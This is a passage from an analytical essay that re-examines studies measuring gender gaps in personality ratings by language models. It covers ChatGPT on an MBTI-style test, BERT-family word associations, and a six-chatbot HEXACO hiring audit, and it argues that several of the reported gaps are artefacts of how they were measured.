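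Besides chance, the order of the answer options can also change the ratings. Rao and colleagues also ran the questionnaire with the options in a fixed order and reported a score for how similar the averages were. Converted back into a distance, that score gives a shift of about 9 points in ChatGPT's average rating of men, roughly four times the distance between its ratings of men and women. A study that used only one order might have found a different gap.

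The claim that GPT-4 showed little gender bias here is therefore wrong, at least by the researchers' own definition. Most of what the calculation missed was the 13-point difference on the thinking scale, which accounts for nearly four-fifths of GPT-4's squared distance.

### Would real men and women pass the test?

Men's and women's self-reports on tests of this kind also differ most on thinking versus feeling. *Jungian personality type preferences of female and male Hungarian leaders* (Szathmári, Czibor and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5,376 questionnaires from Hungarian employees. The test has the same four letter pairs as the Myers-Briggs and a fifth scale for tension versus calm, though it scores the two ends of each scale separately. Based on the published averages, women scored about 1.0 standard deviation higher than men on feeling and about 0.8 lower on thinking.

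The same sample allows a rough comparison with the two types that GPT-4 assigned, which 16Personalities calls Commander (ENTJ) and Protagonist (ENFJ). Among the Hungarians, 11.5% of men and 4% of women were ENTJ, while 8% of men and 17% of women were ENFJ. U.S. figures from the manual of the official Myers-Briggs indicator, reproduced by the Illinois Community College Board (ICCB), show a similar difference. More than half of men were thinking types, and about three-quarters of women were feeling types.

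Such a gap is unsurprising because the questionnaire includes statements like "You are very sentimental" and one about wanting to cry when other people do. These resemble the sentimental side of HEXACO emotionality, on which women also describe themselves very differently from men.

GPT-4's smaller differences mostly fit the Hungarian self-reports as well. The women there scored slightly higher than men on extraversion and intuition and the same on judging. The exception is the fifth scale, where GPT-4 rated women 2 points less turbulent than men, a difference small enough to be chance. Hungarian women described themselves as more tense than men did, by about 0.4 standard deviations, which fits the usual gap in neuroticism. Compared with self-reports, GPT-4's questionable result may therefore be the near-zero gap on this scale, even though a small gap raises its fairness score.

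None of this shows that 13 points is the right gap. The Hungarian sample took a different questionnaire, came from one country and consisted of people in company development programmes. A benchmark would need men's and women's scores on the 16Personalities test itself, preferably with people's ratings of "men" and "women" on the reworded statements, and Rao and colleagues had neither. They found it encouraging that ChatGPT classed accountants as practical "Logisticians" and artists as creative "Campaigners", because this was close to their intuition. But stereotypes are also close to people's intuition, and no accountants or artists took the test.

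The questionnaire is another weakness. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the scientific validity of the Myers-Briggs is unsettled, and they cite an accuracy of 91.2% for the version they used. According to 16Personalities, that number comes from test-takers' ratings, so it shows how many recognised themselves in the result. People also tend to recognise themselves in vague or flattering descriptions.

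The better evidence is the company's own retest of 2,900 people after five to seven months, in which the two sets of scores correlated at 0.74 to 0.83. That is respectable for people describing themselves, but it doesn't show that the questions work when a chatbot answers them about "men". There is also some evidence that tests of this kind leave out useful information, since Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka (2024) found that a Big Five test predicted life outcomes better than one inspired by the Myers-Briggs.

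The choice of test matters less, though, than the decision to count any gap as unfair. A model that gave the neutral answer to every question in every run would score a perfect 1. ChatGPT originally gave neutral replies to everything, which would have scored close to 1. Rao and colleagues had to reword the questions to get rid of these replies.

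## Trait words and gender words in BERT-type models

Rao and colleagues could question a chatbot, but Google's BERT and its relatives can't hold a conversation. They are masked language models, which estimate how likely each word in their vocabulary is to fill a blank in a sentence. To get a personality rating from one, a researcher has to phrase the rating as a fill-in-the-blank sentence. BERT is useful for this because it hasn't been trained to be tactful about men and women, and because the researcher can read its probabilities directly. These models are small and old, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots, but they show clearly how much a gender gap can depend on how a researcher measures it.

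### Names in a Big Five questionnaire

In an early study, *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) adapted the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. They replaced "I" with a name and added a gap, so that "I have excellent ideas" became "David ___ has excellent ideas". The possible answers were "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always", scored from 1 to 5. For BERT, they chose the answer with the highest probability in the gap. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generates text from left to right and doesn't fill gaps, so they calculated the probability of the whole sentence with each answer and chose the answer that made the sentence most probable.

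They ran the questionnaire with 20 male and 20 female names, the most common in the United States over the past century, and converted the average scores into percentiles relative to about a million people who had taken it. We can use these percentiles to express the gaps in human standard deviations if we assume that people's scores follow a bell curve. In the last two columns, a positive number means female names scored higher.

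| Trait | BERT: male, female percentile | GPT-2: male, female percentile | BERT gap | GPT-2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 31, 35 | 50, 42 | 0.11 | −0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 29, 34 | 16, 19 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 49, 68 | 59, 64 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Emotional stability | 47, 56 | 35, 43 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Openness | 39, 39 | 33, 28 | 0.00 | −0.14 |

Female names scored higher than male names on agreeableness, as women do in self-reports, but by a much smaller margin. Female names also scored higher on emotional stability in both models, whereas women score lower than men in self-reports.

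The questionnaire's design may have contributed to the reversal. Most of its emotional stability items describe distress, so a model that tended to put "rarely" rather than "often" after female names, regardless of the item, would rate women as calmer. The wording also produced double negatives, such as "never don't like to draw attention", which Caron and Srivastava suspect the models handled badly.

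Caron and Srivastava describe their samples as too small for significant inferences about gender. The published version of their paper, *Manipulating the Perceived Personality Traits of Language Models* (2023), does not include the test.

### Where the trait words come from

Shrestha and colleagues tested single words instead of using a questionnaire. For each Big Five trait, they used seven positive adjectives from a list by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. The adjectives for agreeableness include "kind", "warm" and "generous", and those for emotional stability include "calm", "relaxed" and "unemotional".

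Shrestha and colleagues also tested four dimensions of character: empathy, order, resourcefulness and serenity. These come from *A virtues approach to personality* (Cawley, Martin and Johnson, 2000), in which 390 people completed a 140-item questionnaire about their own virtues, and their answers fell into four clusters. The 140 terms came from the dictionary and described what a person "ought" to be or do (McGrath and Brown, 2020, *Using the VIA Classification to Advance a Psychological Science of Virtue*). Shrestha and colleagues used 47 such words, including "compassionate" for empathy, "tidy" and "obedient" for order, "courageous" for resourcefulness and "patient" for serenity.

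The character scores cannot be compared with human gender gaps, because psychologists have rarely studied gender using these four dimensions. The closest human data cover a different list of 24 character strengths. *A meta-analysis of gender differences in character strengths* (2019) combined 65 samples with about 1.19 million people. Women scored at least slightly higher on kindness, love, gratitude and appreciation of beauty, and the differences on the other 20 strengths were negligible. *A cross-sectional analysis of male versus female flourishing among 202,898 participants* found no overall difference in self-reported character, though women again scored higher on love and gratitude.

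We might guess that women would score somewhat higher on empathy, because McGrath and Brown match it with a broader cluster of caring strengths. This guess is uncertain because it carries a finding from one list of traits to another, and the lists are loose. The empathy words include "liberal", in its old sense of generous, and the order words include "conservative". When Shrestha and colleagues later added opposites, they used these two words as opposites of each other, so a link between "conservative" and men would raise men's order score and lower their empathy score.

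### One sentence through the method

Shrestha and colleagues illustrate their method with the sentence "The lady is known for her empathy." They first hide "lady" and "her", which would give the gender away. The model then assigns a probability, p, to "lady" in the first gap.

A model may give "lady" a high or low probability in this position regardless of "empathy", so the researchers also hide "empathy" and read the probability of "lady" again as the prior. The association score is log(p/prior), where p is the probability of "lady" when "empathy" is visible. The score is positive if "empathy" makes "lady" more likely and negative if less likely.

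Suppose p is 0.004 and the prior is 0.002. The score for "lady" is then log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. If the probability of "gentleman" is 0.003 with or without "empathy", its score is log 1, or 0. Shrestha and colleagues subtract the female score from the male score, so the gap is −0.69. A negative gap means the trait is more strongly associated with female words, which is the opposite of the sign convention used for Cohen's d so far.

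They repeated this for 94 pairs of gender words, from "he" and "she" to "monk" and "nun", in six sentence templates. Two templates were plain, as in "my mother is cautious". The other four contained the word "personality", as in "she is known for her cautious personality". This gave roughly 9,000 sentences or more per trait, depending on the model.

Some of those sentences are much more natural than others, so the researchers gave natural ones more weight. They measured naturalness by hiding each word in turn and checking how well the model predicted it. The resulting number, called pseudo-perplexity, is lower for more natural sentences. For BERT-large, it is 1.8 for "She is a considerate person" and 13.8 for "She is a concerned person". Each sentence's weight is 1 divided by its pseudo-perplexity, so the first counts nearly eight times as much as the second.

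Finally, they fitted a mixed model, a type of regression that can allow for groups within the data:

association score = gender + an adjustment for the template + an adjustment for the trait word + remaining variation

The two adjustments are "random effects", which treat the six templates and the trait words as samples from all the ones the researchers could have chosen. If "kind" scores high with every gender word, its adjustment accounts for this. The gender term is the gap the researchers report.

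With thousands of sentences, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues therefore also report R², the share of the variation in scores that gender explains, and count a gap as bias only if R² is at least 0.01 (1%). ALBERT-large, one of the seven models, had a seemingly substantial gap of −0.56 for emotional stability, but gender explained at most 0.4% of the variation in its scores for any personality trait, so the gap does not count as bias by this standard.

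### What a word association measures

The calculation starts from a trait and predicts a gender word, while a person rating "women" starts from the gender and judges the trait. But the ratio would be the same in both directions if the model's probabilities were fully consistent with one another, because by Bayes' rule, p(gender given trait) / p(gender) equals p(trait given gender) / p(trait). The ratio measures how much more often two words go together than we would expect from how common each is.

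A link between a trait word and a gender word in text doesn't measure how people score on the trait. Writers tend to mention what is unusual or relevant to a story and leave out what they take for granted, so a link between "calm" and "father" might mean that writers think fathers are calm, or that they found a father's calm worth mentioning. Many trait words also have other uses. "Stable" can describe a hospital patient, and "active" can describe a club member.

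Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, point out that language models learn from everyday language, much of it irrelevant to personality, while surveys record only people's ratings of themselves and others. They compared how 435 personality adjectives group in language models and in human ratings. The three largest dimensions matched well, with similarity coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, but neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently. This is a problem for any comparison with self-reports, because neuroticism has one of the two largest gender gaps in the Big Five. Newer models seem to do better. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) recovered five dimensions that resemble the Big Five and together explain 74.3% of the variation.

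A word association is closer to a stereotype than to a self-report, so the natural human benchmark would be people's ratings of men and women as groups. Shrestha and colleagues compared their scores only with self-reports.

### Results for seven models

The table gives the gap for each trait, with the models ordered by size, from 12 million to 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Negative numbers favour women and positive numbers favour men. Bold marks gaps with an R² of at least 0.01.

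| Trait | ALBERT-base | ALBERT-large | DistilBERT | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.26 | −0.38 | **−0.25** | −0.28 | **−0.39** | **0.71** | **−0.86** |
| Agreeableness | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.21 | **0.61** | **−0.77** |
| Conscientiousness | 0.05 | −0.23 | **−0.23** | −0.20 | **0.54** | **0.64** | **−0.77** |
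| Emotional stability | −0.21 | −0.56 | **−0.21** | −0.18 | −0.08 | **1.01** | −0.26 |
| Openness | −0.20 | 0.12 | −0.16 | −0.27 | 0.15 | 0.35 | **−0.61** |
| *Empathy* | −0.19 | −0.30 | **−0.37** | **−0.36** | −0.19 | **0.99** | **−0.70** |
| *Order* | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.12 | **0.69** | **−0.30** |
| *Resourcefulness* | −0.15 | −0.24 | **−0.22** | −0.30 | −0.20 | **0.86** | **−0.74** |
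| *Serenity* | −0.47 | −0.35 | **−0.36** | −0.33 | **−0.43** | **0.47** | **−1.08** |

Neither ALBERT model has a gap that counts as bias, and the gaps in the other small models are mostly negligible. Shrestha and colleagues also applied the same analysis to occupations in BERT-base. Gender explained half of the variation for male-dominated jobs but at most about 1% for any personality trait, so BERT-base links men to certain jobs far more strongly than it links either gender to any trait.

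The two largest models have the clearest gaps, RoBERTa-large towards female words and BERT-large towards male words. If the logarithms are natural, RoBERTa-large's −0.77 for agreeableness means that an agreeable adjective raised the probability of female words about 2.2 times as much as that of male words. BERT-large's 1.01 for emotional stability then means that an emotionally stable adjective raised the probability of male words about 2.7 times as much as that of female words.

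Shrestha and colleagues find partial agreement with self-reports. Women rate themselves higher on agreeableness, and RoBERTa-large shows the same gap while BERT-large shows the reverse. Men rate themselves higher on emotional stability. BERT-large shows the same gap, DistilBERT leans slightly the other way, and the other models show no meaningful gap. The researchers report general agreement on the remaining three traits because both the models and people show small differences at most. This overstates the agreement for RoBERTa-large, whose largest personality gap is in extraversion, a trait on which men and women barely differ in self-reports.

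The matches may be accidental. RoBERTa-large favours women on all nine dimensions and BERT-large favours men on all nine, so each was bound to match the direction of the human gap on some of them. A fairer comparison subtracts each model's average gap across the Big Five, which leaves the differences between traits. In both models, emotional stability then leans towards men, by 0.39 in RoBERTa-large and 0.35 in BERT-large, and agreeableness leans slightly towards women, by 0.12 and 0.05. This matches the human pattern, but the evidence is weak because the smaller models don't show it consistently.

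Shrestha and colleagues also describe BERT-large's gap for emotional stability as small and the human gap as medium-sized, but this difference comes from the labels. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.5 medium, while the equivalent R² of 0.06 counts as small in the scheme used here. For two groups of equal size, R² = d² / (d² + 4), so the human gaps of d = 0.40 to 0.48 correspond to an R² of 0.04 to 0.05, and BERT-large's R² was 0.041. This near-match still means little, because one figure depends on how much people vary and the other on how much sentences vary.

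The researchers suggest that BERT-large and RoBERTa-large may give opposite results because of differences in training, including the text. About half of RoBERTa's training text is news, while BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia. But BERT-base was trained on the same text as BERT-large and leans slightly towards women on all nine dimensions, so the scores can't simply reflect what the training text contains.

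When Shrestha and colleagues further trained RoBERTa-large on passages with the genders swapped, its agreeableness gap shrank from −0.77 to −0.20, and only the serenity gap remained large enough to count as bias.

### Checks that change the answer

All the trait words so far were positive, so the test lacked the protection that backward items give a questionnaire. To add it, Shrestha and colleagues included opposites, such as "unkind" and "selfish", and reversed their scores. They did this only for RoBERTa-large and left out two templates that make sense only with positive words.

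| RoBERTa-large | Positive words only | Positive and negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.76 | −0.07 |
| Agreeableness | −0.70 | −0.01 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.70 | −0.24 |
| Emotional stability | −0.17 | 0.19 |
| Openness | −0.54 | −0.07 |

The agreeableness gap, where RoBERTa-large had matched self-reports, disappeared. Of the nine dimensions, only resourcefulness still had a gap that counted as bias, and it shrank from −0.75 to −0.40.

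Shrestha and colleagues attribute the change to the negative sentences being more natural and so carrying more weight, but weight alone can't remove a gap. If the model had linked women with "kind" and men with "unkind", reversing the scores for "unkind" would have produced another gap in favour of women, and the average would have stayed large whatever the weights. For the average to fall to zero, the model must have linked the negative words with female words too. RoBERTa-large seems to link female words with descriptions of character in general, good or bad, like a respondent who agrees with every statement about women. The researchers didn't run this check on BERT-large, so its gap of 1.01 for emotional stability could have a similar cause.

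The choice of template matters just as much. In BERT-large, the gap for emotional stability was 2.50 in the two plain templates and 0.28 in the four containing "personality". For agreeableness it was 1.74 and 0.01. None of the gaps in the "personality" templates counted as bias. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that these templates make bias harder to detect. They might equally show that BERT-large has little bias when the sentence makes clear that the adjective describes someone's personality, which is why the researchers included that word in the first place. (The templates also differ in length and structure, so the word itself may not be responsible.)

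The average gap of 1.01 is therefore mostly a result of how many templates of each type the researchers chose. Two plain templates with a gap of 2.50 and four templates containing "personality" with a gap of 0.28 average 1.02. With four plain templates and two containing "personality", the average would have been about 1.76.

The mixed model doesn't solve this problem, although one of its main purposes is to account for differences between templates. It lets each template have a higher or lower average score, but assumes that the gap between men and women is the same in all of them. A model that let the gap vary by template would have shown much more uncertainty about the result.

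It also doesn't adjust for the gender words, many of which are rare or badly matched. "Governess", for example, is paired with "governor". When Shrestha and colleagues replaced the 94 pairs with seven common ones, such as "girl" and "boy", BERT-large's gap for emotional stability fell from 1.01 to 0.28 and its gap for extraversion from 0.71 to 0.11. They call the method only slightly sensitive to the choice of gender words, because R² stayed small. But the new words also changed which traits counted as biased, removing extraversion and adding openness.

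The researchers also sorted the conscientiousness sentences for RoBERTa-large by how natural they were, and found significant gaps mainly among the most natural ones. So this gap, at least, doesn't come from strange sentences that nobody would write.

### Neopronouns and Llama 3.1

Shrestha and colleagues also compared male and female words with five neopronouns ("co", "vi", "xe", "cy" and "ze"), which some people use instead of "he" or "she". In most models the gaps were small or negligible. The exception was the ALBERT family, which showed no bias between men and women. In ALBERT-base, the gaps for trait words were 7.4 to 8.7 in favour of male and female words over neopronouns. A gap of 8 corresponds to a factor of about 3,000.

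The researchers think the likely cause is that the training text, which dates from 2019 or earlier, contained few examples of these pronouns. "Co" and "vi" usually mean something else, such as a company or a Roman numeral. When a sentence contains a word like "generous", it is probably about a person, so a model that hasn't learned "co" as a pronoun will give "co" a much lower probability. If this is the cause, the score doesn't show that ALBERT links the people who use these pronouns with bad character. The fault could still matter if an employer used such a model to score text about someone who uses neopronouns.

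The last test was a small trial with Llama 3.1-8B, a text-generating model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Because it doesn't fill in blanks, Shrestha and colleagues used its loss on each sentence, a measure of how badly it predicts the words. The differences between men and women were between 0.04 and 0.09, and none was significant. Sentences with neopronouns had higher losses than those for men or women on all nine dimensions, and gender explained 15% to 26% of the variation.

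The researchers did not subtract a prior from the loss scores, so the scores are not corrected for how common a word is. A sentence with "xe" will have a high loss whichever trait it mentions, because "xe" is rare. The neopronoun gaps were similar for every trait, ranging from 1.39 to 1.71, which fits this explanation better than a link with particular traits. We also can't compare Llama's tiny gap between men and women directly with RoBERTa-large's −0.77, because the two models were scored differently. Among the seven masked models, larger ones tended to have larger gaps. Llama is more than 20 times the size of RoBERTa-large, but its results give no sign that this trend continues.

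## Six chatbots rate a hired candidate known only by sex

In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) had six chatbots fill in a personality questionnaire in four languages and compared their ratings with people's answers to the same items. In the most striking result, Claude, answering in Korean, rated women as more emotional than men by a margin five times the one in Koreans' self-reports. Claude did rate the two sexes differently, but most of that fivefold difference comes from how the two margins are calculated.

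### A questionnaire about Candidate A

In the prompt, the chatbot is a hiring manager who has decided to hire Candidate A and must now evaluate this person. The only other information about the candidate is their sex. The prompt then lists the 100 items of the HEXACO questionnaire in the third person, such as "She worries about little things", with "he" for a male candidate. The chatbot must return 100 numbers and no explanation.

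Like Rao and colleagues, the researchers tried to keep a chatbot's bias toward certain numbers or positions from skewing the results. For each run, they put the items in a new random order and shuffled the meaning of the numbers, so that 2 might mean "strongly agree" in one run and "disagree" in the next. The scale had six points and no neutral option, so a chatbot couldn't stay in the middle. The researchers then converted the answers to the usual 1-to-5 scale.

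Every model answered 400 times for a male and 400 times for a female candidate in each language, which makes 19,200 completed questionnaires. The models, as they stood in January 2026, were:

| Model | Version | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.2 | United States |
| Claude | Claude Opus 4.5 | United States |
| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States |
| DeepSeek | deepseek-reasoner | China |
| Syn-Pro | syn-pro | Japan and Korea, for the Japanese market |
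| HyperCLOVA X | HCX-007 | Korea |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the figures for the three American chatbots come from versions that many people no longer use.

Choi and colleagues told the chatbots that the candidate had been hired to make stereotyping less likely. Psychologists have found that people rely less on stereotypes once they know something about the individual, and a candidate who has just been hired is presumably competent. The researchers conclude that this information did not weaken the chatbots' stereotypes, but they never tested the prompt without it, so they had no baseline for comparison. It is also unclear why the information should help, since getting a job is little evidence of whether someone cries when other people cry.

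### Emotionality in four languages

The largest gaps were in emotionality. The table gives Cohen's d for each model and language. A positive number means a higher rating for the female candidate. The top row has the self-report gaps from Lee and Ashton's 48-country survey. The survey didn't cover mainland China, so the row uses Hong Kong instead.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
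| *Self-reports* | *0.98 (US)* | *0.41 (Korea)* | *0.47 (Japan)* | *0.65 (Hong Kong)* |
| GPT | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Claude | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| Gemini | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

(The paper's main table gives Gemini 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese, while its appendix has them the other way round.)

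The gaps from the American and East Asian models hardly overlap. All twelve gaps from the American models are larger than Korea's self-report gap, the smallest in the survey, and seven are larger than the largest, Argentina's 1.19. Ten of the twelve gaps from the East Asian models are smaller than Korea's self-report gap. The model gaps span 1.98, from HyperCLOVA X in English to Claude in Korean, which is about 2.5 times the span across all 48 countries.

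In Korean, Claude rated the woman as more emotional than the man on all 16 emotionality items. Some of these items are reverse-scored, so a tendency to agree with statements about women can't explain the result. The largest difference was on the item about wanting to cry when others cry.

Choi and colleagues describe the results as "cross-lingual amplification", saying that when American models answer in another language, their gaps between men and women are two to five times those in local self-reports. That is true of Claude and GPT, but Gemini's ratios are only 1.3 to 1.6. The name is also misleading, because the models' gaps didn't grow outside English. Averaged over the three American models, d was 1.35 in English and between 1.20 and 1.29 in the other languages. GPT's gap nearly halved in Korean. The ratios rise mainly because Korean, Japanese and Hong Kong men and women describe themselves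 as more alike than American men and women do, and the models' gaps don't shrink enough to match.

### The other five factors

In the American models, the gaps on the other factors were at most about half the size of the emotionality gap in the same language. The East Asian models' gaps were mostly small on every factor, and HyperCLOVA X had a larger gap for openness than for emotionality in three of the four languages. The next table averages each model's gaps over the four languages.

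| | Honesty-humility | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.33 | −0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Claude | 0.27 | −0.08 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Gemini | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The largest single figure was 0.51, for GPT's ratings of openness in Japanese. The lowest was −0.22, for Gemini's ratings of agreeableness in Korean.

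In self-reports, women also score higher on honesty-humility, by an average of 0.37 across the 48 countries. GPT and Claude give a gap fairly close to that, and the other models' gaps are well below it. The three American models all rate women as more open, although men and women differ little on this factor in self-reports. The human raters in Löckenhoff and colleagues' survey also overestimated how much more open women are.

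### Matching the total but not the parts

Choi and colleagues sort the results into four patterns. In *concordance*, the model's gap is close enough to the self-report gap that chance could explain the difference. In *suppression*, the model's gap is much smaller, as with DeepSeek in Chinese, where the gap of 0.11 was not clearly different from zero. In *amplification*, it is larger, as with Claude in Korean. In *reorganization*, the gaps are too large for some facets of a factor and too small for others, whatever the factor's total gap.

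One result can fit more than one pattern. Syn-Pro in Japanese is the researchers' main case of concordance, with 0.54 against 0.47 in self-reports, and also their main case of reorganization:

| Facet | Japanese self-reports | Syn-Pro in Japanese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearfulness | 0.41 | 0.26 | −0.15 |
| Anxiety | 0.14 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Dependence | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Sentimentality | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

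The four differences add up to zero. Syn-Pro's female candidate is more sentimental than the self-reports would suggest, but no more anxious than the male one, and in the total these errors cancel out. An employer who checked only the total would conclude that the model was well calibrated for Japan. (The paper describes the anxiety gap as reversed, but −0.04 is too close to zero to tell.)

The researchers describe the patterns without ranking them. That seems right, because a simulated survey should show concordance, while an evaluation of a new employee should show suppression.

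They also checked whether the order of the gaps changed between languages by ranking the 16 emotionality items from the largest gap to the smallest in each language and correlating the rankings. The average correlation between two languages was 0.44, ranging from 0.60 for GPT to 0.13 for HyperCLOVA X. The researchers interpreted HyperCLOVA X's low correlation as a collapse of the English stereotype pattern when the language changes.

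For the models with small gaps, chance is a simpler explanation. With 400 runs per sex, the gap on a single item is uncertain by about 0.14 either way. HyperCLOVA X's whole emotionality gap in English was 0.06, so it had hardly any pattern in English to begin with. The evidence is better for Claude, whose gaps are large. Its English item rankings correlated at 0.83 with its Japanese rankings but at only 0.26 with its Korean ones.

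Even then, differences in the wording of the items may be responsible. One English item describes the candidate as very fearful of physical danger, but the official Korean version describes the candidate as *more frightened than other people* in danger. Another English item says that the candidate worries a lot less than most people, and the Korean version is about not worrying needlessly. A model that associates the same traits with men and women in both languages could still rank these items differently.

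### Where the factor of five comes from

For the self-reports, Cohen's d is the gap between the sexes divided by the spread between people. For the chatbots, Choi and colleagues divided the gap by the spread between repeated runs of one model. Candidate A is the same hypothetical person in all 400 runs, so this spread only measures how consistently the model answers.

Suppose women in some country rate themselves 3.24 on emotionality and men 3.00, with a spread of 0.60. The gap is 0.24 points, so d is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.4. A chatbot's ratings average the same 3.24 for the female candidate and 3.00 for the male candidate, but they vary by only 0.12 from run to run, so its d is 0.24 / 0.12 = 2.0. The audit's method would count the chatbot as exaggerating the difference between women and men fivefold, even though its averages match people's self-reports exactly.

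The problem gets worse as the model's ratings become more consistent. If the model gave the correct average for each sex every time, the spread would be zero and d would be infinite.

A similar gap in points can produce a much larger d when scores vary less. In *Accounting for Individual Differences in Decision-Making Competence*, women averaged 3.33 on HEXACO emotionality and men 3.00, with standard deviations of 0.56 and 0.49, so the gap of 0.33 points gives a d of 0.63. In Korean, Claude rated the female candidate 3.22 and the male candidate 2.81. That gap of 0.41 points is only slightly larger, but its d is 2.04 because the standard deviation of Claude's ratings was 0.20.

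A model's scores are tightly bunched partly because emotionality is an average of 16 items. In Claude's Korean runs, d was about 0.7 for a typical single item, 1.0 to 1.4 for the facets and 2.04 for the whole factor. Much of the run-to-run variation is random, so a high answer on one item is often offset by a low answer on another. People's answers cancel out less, because someone who worries about small things probably also worries about big ones.

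Other researchers have run into the same problem. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models answer the questions from 14 psychology experiments at different temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). At the two lowest temperatures, they found 12 effect sizes above 4, the largest 21.6. None of the human effect sizes was above 2, including those from other experiments in the same replication project. In most experiments, the models' effects shrank as the temperature rose.

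Choi and colleagues used the same fairly high temperature for every model, which avoids such extremes. The models still aren't comparable, because the spread ranged from 0.19 for Gemini in Korean to 0.40 for DeepSeek in Japanese.

### The gaps in human units

The appendix gives the raw gap, in points on the scale from 1 to 5, for Claude in Korean and for the two groups of models. The American models averaged 0.33 points, about four times the East Asian models' 0.08. Choi and colleagues get a ratio of five when they use d, so the difference between the two groups doesn't come from the choice of formula.

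The appendix also reports a d that uses a "pooled" standard deviation. With equal numbers of male and female runs, pooling the two standard deviations should give nearly the same d as averaging them. But the pooled d values for Claude's Korean facets are about half the main ones (0.81 instead of 1.44 for fearfulness), probably because they use the spread of answers to single items. However it was calculated, the pooled d still divides by how much the model's answers vary, and none of the alternatives allows a like-for-like comparison between a chatbot and people.

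We can make this comparison because the appendix lists the standard deviation for every model and language. Multiplying d by that standard deviation gives the raw gap, which we can then divide by the standard deviation of people's scores. Lee and Ashton found that standard deviations on the six HEXACO factors are typically around 0.60. The table uses that figure for all four countries, so the results are approximate.

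| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-reports* | *0.98* | *0.41* | *0.47* | *0.65* |
| GPT | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Claude | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Gemini | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

This changes most of the conclusions. Claude's gap in Korean falls from five times the self-report gap to 1.7 times. In English, GPT and Claude go from exaggerating the difference between American men and women to understating it. GPT comes close to the self-reports in Korean and Chinese, and Claude does in Chinese. The only clear exaggerations left are Claude's in Korean and Japanese and GPT's in Japanese. The chatbots' gaps now span 0.84, barely more than the 0.78 between Korea and Argentina.

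Claude's raw gap was 0.41 points in both English and Korean. Its published gap grew from 1.49 in English to 2.04 in Korean only because its answers varied less in Korean, with a spread of 0.20 instead of 0.28.

If we replace the human spread of 0.60 with 0.525, the average of the men's and women's spreads in the decision-making study, every model's gap rises by about 14%. Claude's gap in Korean is then 1.9 times the self-report gap, while Claude's and GPT's gaps in English are still below the American self-report gap. They would match it only if the human spread were about 0.43. I trust the English column most, because Lee and Ashton's figure comes from people who answered in English. Koreans may well vary more or less than those people did.

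The other five factors have the same problem, and the appendix lists spreads only for emotionality. If their spreads were similar to those for emotionality, GPT's 0.33 for honesty-humility would shrink to roughly 0.14 in human units, and no chatbot's gap would be close to the one in self-reports.

The spreads also suggest that the models that look fairest may have answered at random. A program that chose randomly among the six answers to each item would produce emotionality scores with a spread of about 0.34 and no gap between the sexes. HyperCLOVA X's spreads were 0.34 to 0.38, and its gaps were close to zero. This doesn't prove that it answered at random, because real variation could produce the same spread. But it is hard to apply a scale on which 2 means "strongly agree" and 5 means "strongly disagree" consistently across 100 items, and a model that fails to do so will look unbiased.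 Random answers would put its scores on all six factors near 3, the middle of the scale, so those scores could be used to check.

### An observer with nobody to observe

Choi and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of the comparison. The chatbots described someone else, while the people in the survey described themselves, so the rater, the person rated and the way of arriving at an answer all differ. The researchers say their ratios compare magnitudes and do not imply that the two scores measure the same thing. They chose self-reports because these use the same items and because self-reports and observer reports on the HEXACO show similar differences between men and women.

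That last point is well supported. Among 2,868 students whom Lee and Ashton studied in pairs, the emotionality gap was 1.23 when the students described themselves and 1.28 when a friend, partner or relative described them. (Both are larger than the 0.92 in the online sample from the same paper.)

But these observers had known each other for five years on average. The chatbots filled in the observer form with no one to observe, so they could draw only on their associations with men and women, and their answers are effectively group ratings. The natural benchmark would be people given the same task and prompt, but Choi and colleagues had no such raters. This could matter because people's beliefs understated the gap in neuroticism in Löckenhoff and colleagues' survey. If the same holds for emotionality, a chatbot that matches self-reports would still show a stronger stereotype than most people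 do.

### Why the language might matter

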